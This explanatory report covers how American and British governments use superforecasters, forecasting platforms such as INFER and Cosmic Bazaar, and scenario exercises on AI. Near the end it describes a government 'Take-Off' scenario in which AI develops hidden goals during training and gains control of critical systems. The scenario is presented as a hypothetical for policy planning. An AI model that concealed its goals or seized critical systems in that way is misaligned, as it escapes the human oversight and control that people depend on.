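# How governments use superforecasters, expert panels and forecasting platforms on AI questions

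## What forecasting panels are and why governments began to use them

A forecasting panel is a group of people who each estimate the probability of a future event. An organiser combines their answers into one estimate and later checks it against what happened. American national security agencies have experimented with numerical forecasting since the 1990s, mostly of wars, coups and political crises. Using it to plan for artificial intelligence is a newer idea.

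Forecasting panels appeal to officials who have to plan for AI because their advisers can disagree widely. One may say that machines will do most office work within a few years, and another that this is decades away. Often neither names a date or a test that would settle the matter, and nobody goes back to see who was closer. In *Asking Better Questions*, Dardaman and Gupta (2023) describe public servants and company leaders writing AI policy in reaction to advances that had already surprised them. They partly blame the way experts get a hearing, which depends on reputation, experience and communication skills but doesn't require a record of accurate prediction. Established experts also have little to gain from making a public claim that could turn out false.

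Vague wording makes the problem worse. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a chance of 10% or 90%, depending on context. A forecaster who is wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or is just late. A prediction that human-level AI is "coming soon", for example, sets no date by which it could be proved wrong.

Intelligence agencies make predictions as part of their work, but Friedman and Zeckhauser observed in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community also did not systematically score its own estimates. Many scholars and officials believed that critics who called the community inaccurate were generalising from a few cases, but without scores nobody could tell whether that defence was right.

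### Questions, forecasters and scores

A forecasting panel starts with a question that specifies an event, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for how, when and by what source someone will settle the answer. One question from 2011 was how likely Silvio Berlusconi was to leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Under its resolution criteria, resignation, electoral defeat or a lost confidence vote would all count.

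There are two common ways to collect forecasts. In a prediction poll, people enter a probability, revise it when they like, and earn a score for accuracy. In a prediction market, they trade contracts. A price of $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date implies a roughly 60% chance of a test. Both methods combine many people's judgments into a single probability, called an aggregate.

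Organizers also choose who answers the questions. A superforecaster is someone selected for an exceptionally accurate record on many scored questions, whatever their profession. Members of an expert panel are selected for their knowledge of the subject and may never have had a forecast scored. Some expert panels use the Delphi method, in which members make estimates, read the group's reasons and estimate again.

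Scoring rests on two ideas. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is not enough by itself. If three in ten of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but has not helped an official decide which events to worry about.

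The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, penalises both faults. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

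The original version of the Brier score adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, so the same successful 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, and the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. On yes-or-no questions, this score is always double the one on the 0-to-1 scale. Papers use both versions, so a score of 0.2 can be mediocre on the 0-to-1 scale or very good on the 0-to-2 scale.

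The rule also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. On the 0-to-1 version, she should expect an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is zero when she reports her true belief. The second term comes from the uncertainty in the question itself. A forecaster who correctly says 70% will still average 0.21 on such questions, so raw scores mean little unless the forecasters being compared answered the same questions.

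### The IARPA tournament

Evidence that some people are reliably good at forecasting came largely from one American programme. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had earlier collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 political experts and found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But that study, published in 2005, measured how experts usually perform. They took part anonymously and received no prize for being right.

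Government attempts had also met political opposition. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a prediction market on geopolitical events and closed it the same year after an outcry over people betting on national security. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists it among more than a dozen American forecasting programmes since 1994.

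The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five university-based groups recruited their own forecasters, combined the forecasts however they liked, and competed on Brier scores. The intelligence community picked the questions, which covered topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe.

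The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American (76%) and most were men (83%). Those who answered enough questions earned $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy.

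Random assignment made the project an experiment as well as a contest. Some volunteers got no training. Others took a module of about 45 minutes, and the more effective version taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Separately, the project assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, to join teams that argued online, or to trade in a market. After the first year, the top 2%, 60 people, became the first superforecasters, and the project put them in five teams of 12.

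The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

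Superforecasters scored about as well in the first week of a question as trained people working alone did in the last week, when much more news was available. For anyone who wants early warning, that lead time is probably the most useful finding in the study.

Luck does not explain it either, because lucky forecasters should have fallen back towards the average the following year, and these did not. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same result for two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

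However, we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from talent. Forecasters were randomly assigned to training and to ordinary teams, but not to the elite teams, whose members had better records, better colleagues and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this, and wanted to test how ordinary forecasters would do if told they were promising.

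Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best method beat the other teams by 40% and the plain average of a control group, made up of untrained people working alone, by 60%. These percentages compare error scores, not numbers of correct calls. The method's forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all question-days. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a different set of margins, 60% and then 78% over the control group in successive years, and 30% to 70% over university rivals.

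Recruiting and keeping better forecasters added roughly 10% to the total, training about 10%, and teams or markets about another 10%. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added 35% over a simple average. The main method was "extremizing". Each forecaster has only part of the available evidence, so the average of their forecasts tends to be too close to 0.5, and the algorithm pushes it towards 0 or 1. These calculations produced the largest single gain, and an agency could apply them to forecasts from its own staff.

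### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secrets?

The best-known claim about the project is that superforecasters were "over 30% more accurate" than US intelligence analysts who forecast the same events with classified information. It appears in *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the research. Dardaman and Gupta repeat a version of the claim to an audience of AI policymakers. The evidence behind it supports a narrower claim.

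These analysts traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened on the government's classified network in 2010. Players used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market.

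Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions running from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later explained what that figure covers and conceded that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. The winning method pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters. No data exist on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and the project had no superforecaster-only market that year to compare with the analysts' market.

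The "30%" figure also predates the study's results. It appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what data Ignatius had seen.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, re-examined the comparison and concluded that the method accounted for part of the gap between the project's forecasters and the analysts. The winning algorithm gave people more or less weight according to their past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts had only a prediction market with little trading. When the review compared the two groups' markets, the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts. The simple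 average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The project's researchers had also chosen the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several alternatives came within 2% of it.

Good Judgment's reply relies on indirect evidence from the following year, when superforecasters had their own market. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the pooled method that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that a superforecaster market might also have beaten them, but the comparison spans two different years, and finding no significant difference does not show that the two methods are equally accurate.

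It is still remarkable that forecasts from people without security clearances, pooled by a good algorithm, gave better probabilities than a market of people who could read secret reports. But this isn't a finding about superforecasters as such, and it is weak evidence about expertise. One commenter on the Arb review noted that nobody knows whether analysts on the market kept to their own fields. A specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

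The classified market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary written reports, but the comparison has its own problem. The reports gave likelihoods in words, so the researchers had a few experienced analysts read them and infer numbers. The readers' average scores ran from 0.145 to 0.362, and the obvious criticism is that a reader who was good at forecasting made the reports look good too.

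### How the classified market ended

The market was accurate, but its funding ran out in 2020. IARPA develops methods rather than running them, so it needed another office to take over the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, accepted the job but later handed it back, and IARPA's leadership decided that running a mature system was outside its mission. One insider guessed that finished intelligence estimates had cited the market 10 to 20 times in total. Nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the tournament's poll forecasts in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the training module.

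Those interviews, with 25 officials and analysts who knew the programmes firsthand, suggest some reasons. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics: no office owned the tool, analysts gained nothing by citing it, and a numerical record could embarrass them. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers lacked interest, and one interviewee argued that big foreign policy choices rarely depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Forty-eight percent thought too few people knew the forecasts were good. One former analyst had taken the participants for "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job". Only 8% said the platforms were hard to use, and only 8% said they were opaque. The sample came through personal contacts, so the percentages are rough, but the order of the complaints is plausible.

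The questions may have been part of the problem. IARPA wanted to measure accuracy, which takes many questions that can be settled quickly and clearly. According to *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo urging a new programme, the tournaments used such questions at the expense of policy relevance. Ciocca and colleagues similarly find that some earlier programmes advanced the science without a clear user in mind. The National Intelligence Council tried again with a new platform in 2021.

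### What is different about AI questions

All of this evidence comes from questions that settled soon. In the project's first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so the organisers could identify the top 2% of forecasters after a single eight-month season. AI policy often requires forecasts over longer periods. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has asked whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. Forecasters may wait decades for a score on that question, so officials can't yet choose them by their record on questions like it.

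Definitions also cause more trouble with AI questions. Nobody was going to dispute whether Berlusconi was still prime minister, but whether an AI system has reached "human level" depends on the tasks, which humans it is compared with, and how much help it gets. Metaculus has made this more concrete by asking when an AI will score in the top 2% on a Mensa admission test. That result can be checked, but an education ministry or a defence planner might reasonably doubt that it is what they wanted to know.

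The forecasting technique is also harder to apply to AI. Probability training taught people to start with comparable past cases, which are plentiful for leadership changes or border clashes. There are few for machines that can do most intellectual work, and forecasters can disagree about which of those is the right comparison. And the technology changes while people are making their estimates. Dardaman and Gupta note that users can draw new abilities out of a model well after its release, and that research breakthroughs, computing supply, regulation and geopolitics can each change the pace of progress.

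Subject knowledge may therefore matter more here than it did on IARPA's questions. Technicalities and colleagues suggest recruiting machine-learning researchers who are keen to forecast and keeping the ones who score well. They gave that idea 40%.

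## Platforms built for the US government, from Foretell to RAND

Finding out which machine-learning researchers can forecast AI well takes years of asking them questions and scoring their answers. A government can run a standing platform to do this, with its own pool of forecasters and a growing record, or it can buy forecasts from outsiders when it wants them. The longest-running American standing platform with AI among its topics opened in 2020 and had closed by August 2026. It had three hosts, and from 2022 it relied largely on charitable funding.

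### Three hosts

The platform began as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Crowds can forecast specific near-term events well, but policymakers tend to ask broader questions. As Axios reported in *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), CSET tried to address this by writing three scenarios. One described a tense economic and security balance between the United States and China, a second described a growing global AI industry with tensions easing, and the third described a breakdown of globalisation in which each country developed AI more on its own. Foretell's 1,000 members then forecast figures that would help distinguish between the scenarios, such as US–China trade and the size of Defense Department grants for AI.

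CSET published the early results that October in *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020). The forecasts pointed towards more tension between the two countries and more Pentagon funding for AI research. It isn't clear how they would have changed an official's decisions.

In January 2022 Foretell, which had drawn more than 2,000 forecasters, became part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Its new host was the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland, one of 14 university centres that work for the Defense Department. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, ran the site with ARLIS and stayed on until the end. ARLIS's chief scientist announced the change in a letter to forecasters, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022). US government policymakers would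 now define the questions, and the answers would directly support policy guidance and resource decisions.

RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took over the platform in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024), requests for questions now came from RAND's own researchers and the policymakers they supported. Officials could still get forecasts, but many of the forecasts now went to a RAND analyst first.

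### What forecasters did and what agencies received

INFER described its government partners only as "elements of" the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the State Department in its end-of-year review, *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (INFER, 2022). Its staff worked with these partners to choose four subjects for the first year: US competitiveness in AI, the global AI race, microelectronics and synthetic biology. The staff then broke each subject into shorter-term questions, much as CSET had done with its scenarios.

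Anyone could apply to forecast. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) asked participants to give a short written reason with each forecast and to update their forecasts several times a month. The crowd forecast started as a plain average. Staff planned to switch later to methods that gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and the RAND version of the page still described this as a future change in September 2024. If the change never came, the programme went without the kind of statistical improvement that had helped the Good Judgment Project most.

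In 2022 INFER had more than 900 active forecasters, including 86 "Pros" whom the staff had picked for their performance and paid. The Pros made nearly 20,000 of that year's roughly 33,000 forecasts, or about 60%, so agencies reading INFER's reports were getting forecasts from something closer to a paid panel with added volunteers than a crowd. This probably helped accuracy, since the Pros did better than the site average.

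Under RAND, Pros earned a monthly stipend, and team leaders were paid for recruiting other forecasters and keeping them active. There were also occasional prizes, and talks by specialists and former senior intelligence officials. In a 2023 challenge on the future of AI, INFER's *Mission: AI Advancement* gave people one entry in a prize draw for every forecast they submitted, whether or not it was right, with $250 each for the first three winners.

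Government readers received quarterly reports on each subject and alerts when the crowd's forecasts changed sharply. The 2022 alerts covered protests in Russia, plans for chip factories in Europe, the Italian election and a predicted fall in China's chip production. Each report gave the probabilities, how they had moved, and the forecasters' reasons. INFER's staff wrote that government readers found this context at least as valuable as the forecasts themselves. I would take that seriously as evidence of what officials want, although the staff did not say how they had found out.

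Nobody in an agency has time to read thousands of comments explaining forecasts, so in 2023 the staff began using language models to summarise them. Forecasters could use such tools for research but had to credit them, and the RAND team banned posts that a chatbot appeared to have written. The team told forecasters that government readers would see their reasoning and that it expected original analysis.

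### The government-only site

The original plan included a separate site for government staff. Russell's letter described the public site as one of several, and INFER's 2022 participant guide referred to separate platforms for people inside and outside government as if both already existed. But in December 2022 the staff were still promising a government-wide internal site for 2023. Their next review, *Looking back* (INFER, 2023), lists a mobile app and several partnerships but no internal site. When the programme moved to RAND, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) described INFER as a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future".

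A site for officials could have run without any public notice. The simpler explanation is that it never opened.

A public site limits what officials can ask. Foreign governments can read the questions too, and INFER posted only questions that people could answer from open sources. An official considering an unannounced rule on chip exports could hardly list the options there and ask what each would lead to, even though those forecasts would be the most useful for making the decision.

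### Who paid

CSET paid for Foretell's early development. In September 2021 Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, forecasting and other causes, recommended a two-year grant of $7,993,780 to ARLIS for two forecasting platforms. In August 2024 it gave RAND $3.4 million over two years. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* (2024), a grant record from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, states that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he chose, including on the platform. The stated purpose was to inform RAND's work.

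The two awards total about $11.4 million. We can't calculate a cost per question because the first grant was for two platforms and the public record covers only one.

Charitable money let the programme start without waiting for an agency to fund it, but it also meant that no agency had to defend the programme in its own budget. The intelligence community's earlier prediction market had closed when no government office would keep it, and INFER and its successor had a similar weakness. Officials could like the reports without having a stake in the platform's survival.

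### The record on AI questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 written reasons over seven seasons. It also records 409 published questions, of which the staff scored 298. The total of 409 looks low compared with the annual reviews, which report 115 questions in 2023 and 124 in 2024, while the Pros alone answered 233 in 2022. Some questions ran across more than one year or covered several time periods, so the reviews may include them more than once.

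Activity seems to have peaked before RAND took over. INFER reported 30% more forecasts in 2023 than in 2022, which implies about 43,000 that year. There were 32,565 in 2024.

One of the better AI forecasts in the archive dates from the Foretell period. In a 2021 question, the staff asked for the ratio of Chinese to American papers among the most cited 1% of AI papers. The ratio for 2021 was 0.92, meaning that China had nearly caught up. The 78 forecasters put 27% on a ratio between 0.8 and 0.9 and 22% on the correct range, 0.9 to 1. Their median was about 0.9, very close to the actual ratio. They also reasonably gave roughly a one-in-four chance that China had already drawn level or moved ahead.

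Only 31 people answered a similar question the next year, *Which country will have published the second most "high impact" journal articles* on AI (2022). They gave the European Union, the correct answer, a 76% chance. Even a platform with thousands of members can have only a few dozen people forecasting on any one question.

Other questions were about what governments would do. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed its allies to do the same. INFER asked which of them would announce by the end of March 2023 that they were joining. *Will U.S. allies go along with new export controls on China?* (Frick, 2023) reported the crowd's forecasts on 6 March, and the archived question, *Will any of the following countries announce on or before 31 March* (2023), gives the final forecasts.

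Two questions from 2025 concerned American policy. *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered AI chips, access to cloud computing, and model weights, the numbers that a trained AI system runs on. The other question was *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* AI before 2026. The programme's *Forecasted Questions* pages (2025) provide the earlier forecasts for both, and showed in December how far the crowd had moved since May.

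| Event | Earlier crowd forecast | Final crowd forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan joins the US chip controls by 31 March 2023 | 57% (6 March) | 51% | Happened |
| The Netherlands joins by the same date | 58% (6 March) | 12% | Happened |
| South Korea joins by the same date | 25% (6 March) | 12% | Did not happen |
| Broad new US export controls on AI take effect, May to December 2025 | About 55% (9 May) | 5% | Did not happen |
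| A federal law regulating AI passes before 2026 | About 4% (1 May) | 1% | Did not happen |

The Dutch forecast was the odd one out, falling from 58% in early March, when the press was reporting a deal, to 12% by the close, and the Netherlands did join. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, the earlier forecast scores 0.18 and the later one 0.77, so an official who checked the site in the last days of March would have got a worse forecast than one who checked three weeks earlier. The archive shows the daily average but not individual forecasts or any explanation, so we don't know why the forecast fell. Forecasters may have disagreed about what counted as joining, although the resolution criteria required following only some of the US measures.

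The crowd ended up on the right side of the 2025 export controls question, with a final forecast of 5%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the chance of an event usually falls as its deadline approaches. An official or a chip company making plans in May would have seen a forecast of about 55%, which scores 0.30 when the event does not happen, slightly worse than a forecast of 50%. The question also excluded controls aimed at a single country, so a low forecast didn't mean that the US government would leave chip exports alone, though a reader who saw only the probability could easily have thought it did.

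The question about a federal law had strict criteria too. A bill had to become law, name AI explicitly and create binding requirements. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not count. The crowd never seems to have thought this likely, and it was right. But most people who follow Congress could have predicted the same, so we can learn little from this question about whether the platform added anything.

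### Uses the programme reported

A forecast has reach if a decision-maker saw it, and influence if it changed the decision. The annual reviews contain some evidence of reach, most of it about subjects other than AI.

In 2022 the staff described their reports as support for government decision-making but didn't name a decision or government document that used the reports. The most specific office they mentioned was the State Department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which took part in a session with the Pros. Its participation isn't evidence that the bureau used a forecast.

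The 2023 review describes workshops that INFER held on Iran's nuclear programme and its influence over armed groups, with experts from inside and outside the US intelligence and defence sectors. INFER followed these with reports in October and November, and also wrote reports to help analysts watch for disruption to chip supplies. The clearest case involving AI was the Phoenix Challenge, a Defense Department-funded seminar for senior officials and policy experts. INFER's forecasters and the attendees answered the same questions about AI's effect on mass media and misinformation. According to the staff, the two groups' answers differed strikingly, and the difference contributed to the discussion. So some senior people probably discussed the programme's AI forecasts in person. The review doesn't give the numbers or name anyone who acted on them.

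INFER also exchanged questions that year with Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's platform, and brought some of its forecasters together with forecasters from Google.

By 2024 the named users were mostly RAND staff. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) lists these projects:

| Project | Named user | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| China's ability to make advanced chip tools | Ying Yi Dang, a RAND policy fellow | Would "help inform proposed policy actions" |
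| Russian disinformation in Germany | RAND's Information Warfare Research Team | A one-year outlook for researchers |
| Security in Africa | RAND researchers | Planned for future commentaries |
| Security hotspots, including China's AI technology | An unnamed US government "stakeholder" | Part of a wider effort to make decision-makers aware of unlikely but serious events |

The chip-tool project, in which RAND compared the crowd's forecasts with those of its own analysts, is the most closely tied to AI policy. It had a named user and could plausibly have led to a recommendation, but none had yet been made when the review appeared. RAND had a government client for the hotspots project, but outsiders can't check who the client was or what it did with the forecasts.

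A platform may also have an effect through the people it trains. Lennart Heim began forecasting on Foretell, became a Pro, and worked at RAND on the computing power behind AI. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim recalls seeing signs while forecasting that computing power was becoming more important, before Nvidia's share price made it obvious, and describes using forecasts to keep up with the assumptions behind export controls. This is one person's recollection in RAND's own publicity, and Heim was already interested in evidence-based policy. Still, I find it easier to believe that the platform helped an analyst think about chips than that a quarterly report changed a minister's or cabinet secretary's mind.

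### The closure

RAND gave no public sign in 2025 that the programme was ending. Its May brochure (RAND, 2025) repeated the aim of making the programme the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. In December the site still showed live forecasts, and the OECD's *Crowdsourced forecasting in support of government foresight* (2025) featured a masterclass by Christopher Dictus, who worked on the programme.

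By August 2026 the site was a read-only archive with a notice that the programme "has concluded". The notice does not include a closing date or a reason, and RAND does not seem to have published either elsewhere. The programme probably ended in 2026, because staff settled questions that ran to 31 December 2025. Open Philanthropy's two-year gift would have run out at about that time, so a lack of money is an obvious possible reason, but nobody involved has publicly linked the closure to funding.

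The archive keeps the questions, the crowd's forecasts, the outcomes and the leaderboards, which rank people by how they did relative to the crowd. RAND still works on forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting to the methods intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning, without replacing them. That approach could work without a public site, but it would need analysts who are willing to use it.

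### The National Intelligence Council's pilot

The intelligence community had meanwhile been trying to build its own platform. The National Intelligence Council's new effort was still at the pilot stage in June 2022. Ciocca and colleagues described it that month as a recently announced plan and a chance to change how intelligence analysis reaches policymakers. An internal platform could have avoided two of INFER's problems, because officials could have asked about secret matters and the forecasts would have come from inside the organisation that writes the assessments.

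The council appears to have published no results from the pilot, and there is no public account of how many people took part, whether they forecast anything about AI, or whether or when it stopped. A classified programme could be running today without outsiders knowing.

The best hint is a Federation of American Scientists memo written for the administration that took office in 2025. It urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the council, to "resume" studying and using crowd forecasting, which suggests its authors knew of no active programme. The memo also blamed the failure of earlier attempts largely on internal politics.

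Their plan would involve officials in writing questions, give policymakers a simple way to request forecasts, and add the results to regular intelligence briefings. It also called for a review of how forecasts had affected decisions, which INFER's published reviews never covered. The memo suggested that an experienced federally funded research centre run the pilot, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center or the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed.

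## Forecasting and foresight inside the British government

The British government opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the same year that funding ran out for the American intelligence agencies' prediction market. Departments that plan for AI can also turn to the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which provides scientific advice across government. Its scenarios describe possible futures that officials can test their plans against, and GO-Science chose not to attach probabilities to them.

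### Cosmic Bazaar

The platform belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a Cabinet Office post whose small team sets standards for intelligence analysis across government. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year, or about eight each. They included diplomats, police officers, spies and other civil servants. Only around 200 people took part regularly in any month, so a small core probably made most of the forecasts, as the paid Pros did on INFER.

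Between 30 and 40 questions were open at a time. Forecasters predicted whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, how far Arctic sea ice would retreat and how far covid rates would fall. The site ranked the forecasters by accuracy alone.

Participants could use only public information, even if their jobs gave them access to secrets. This probably made it easier to include so many departments and foreign allies, but it also removed the one clear advantage intelligence officers have over well-read members of the public.

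The government does not seem to have published the platform's accuracy scores or a list of its questions, so outsiders can't check whether officials forecast well or how often the questions were about AI.

### The exchange with INFER

The clearest public evidence of AI questions on Cosmic Bazaar comes from its partnership with INFER, the American platform. INFER (2023) announced the partnership in February 2023, when the British site had 2,000 forecasters. Both platforms would post identical questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, and members would answer on their own site. Staff would then look for agreement, disagreement and early warnings.

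This could have been a cleaner test than the earlier contest between American analysts and the Good Judgment Project. Both crowds worked from public sources, so if British officials had done better on the AI questions, secret reports could not have explained the difference.

INFER closed the topic on 1 January 2024 and published a leaderboard of its members, who had answered up to six questions each. The leader had a relative Brier score of −0.15, where a negative score means a smaller error than the rest of the crowd's. Seven of the top 20 had answered just one question. Neither side seems to have published the British scores or a comparison of the two crowds.

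Six questions on three subjects would have been too few to show much about which crowd forecast better anyway. If the two crowds were equally good, so that each question was like a coin toss, one would still beat the other on at least four of the six about two times in three.

### How the platform ended

Cosmic Bazaar has reportedly closed. A former Treasury official who now works on forecasting outside government has written that the UK shut its internal forecasting market. No official announcement, closing date or explanation seems to be public.

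In a notice from August 2022, the Cabinet Office (2022) recorded a one-year contract worth £150,050 with Cultivate Labs, the company that ran INFER's site. The contract began that April and covered "hosting and analytics of an online Platform". Officials filed it under forecasting software, so the platform was very likely Cosmic Bazaar, though the notice doesn't name it. If so, the platform cost about £75 a year for each of its 2,000 forecasters, excluding staff time.

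On 23 August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers of crowd forecasting software to come forward. It wanted an off-the-shelf product for combining numerical forecasts on "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The invitation closed a month later, and no contract seems to have followed. Officials might have been replacing a platform that had closed or looking for a new supplier for one still running.

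### How GO-Science builds its scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 to inform the international AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, and published the scenarios in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. GO-Science warned that it might have missed evidence because it worked so quickly, and that parts of the report could soon be out of date.

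The team began by choosing five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. They were the capability of AI systems, who owns and can use them, their safety, how widely people use them, and relations between countries. For each one, the team described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

Next, the team compared every outcome with every other and threw out inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each. A scenario could therefore make the final five even if every expert thought it unlikely.

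The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026, after AI had advanced. The team rewrote all the evidence and changed the list of uncertainties after comments from reviewers. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and moved constraints on AI development, such as shortages of data and computing power, under capability.

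Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, running from the lowest to the highest outcome the team considers plausible for 2030. A score of 1 for capability means that AI systems automate many digital tasks but struggle with long, open-ended ones. A 5 means that they outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and learn from their mistakes. A high score can be bad news, since a 5 for job displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers.

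| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
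| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the first two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. AI causes little disruption in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download have almost caught up with the best private ones, giving both businesses and criminals access to cheap AI.

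Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score. In both, AI can do most of the tasks a remote worker could. But in Augmented Growth, companies keep people involved, create new jobs and use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, they replace their staff, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad. This pair is probably the most useful part of the set for officials, because it shows how much could depend on what companies and governments do, even if everyone knew how capable AI would be.

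In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at almost everything from 2029 onwards. It has also developed hidden goals during training and gained control of critical systems. The 2023 version scored 4 for safety because one system might have become too general for anyone to test fully. The team cut the score to 1 when it merged the scenario with another from 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI, and made the danger explicit.

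The biggest change in tone comes from Augmented Growth, a largely favourable scenario that the team added to balance risks with opportunities. The team had left out such scenarios in 2023 because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers a problem to solve.

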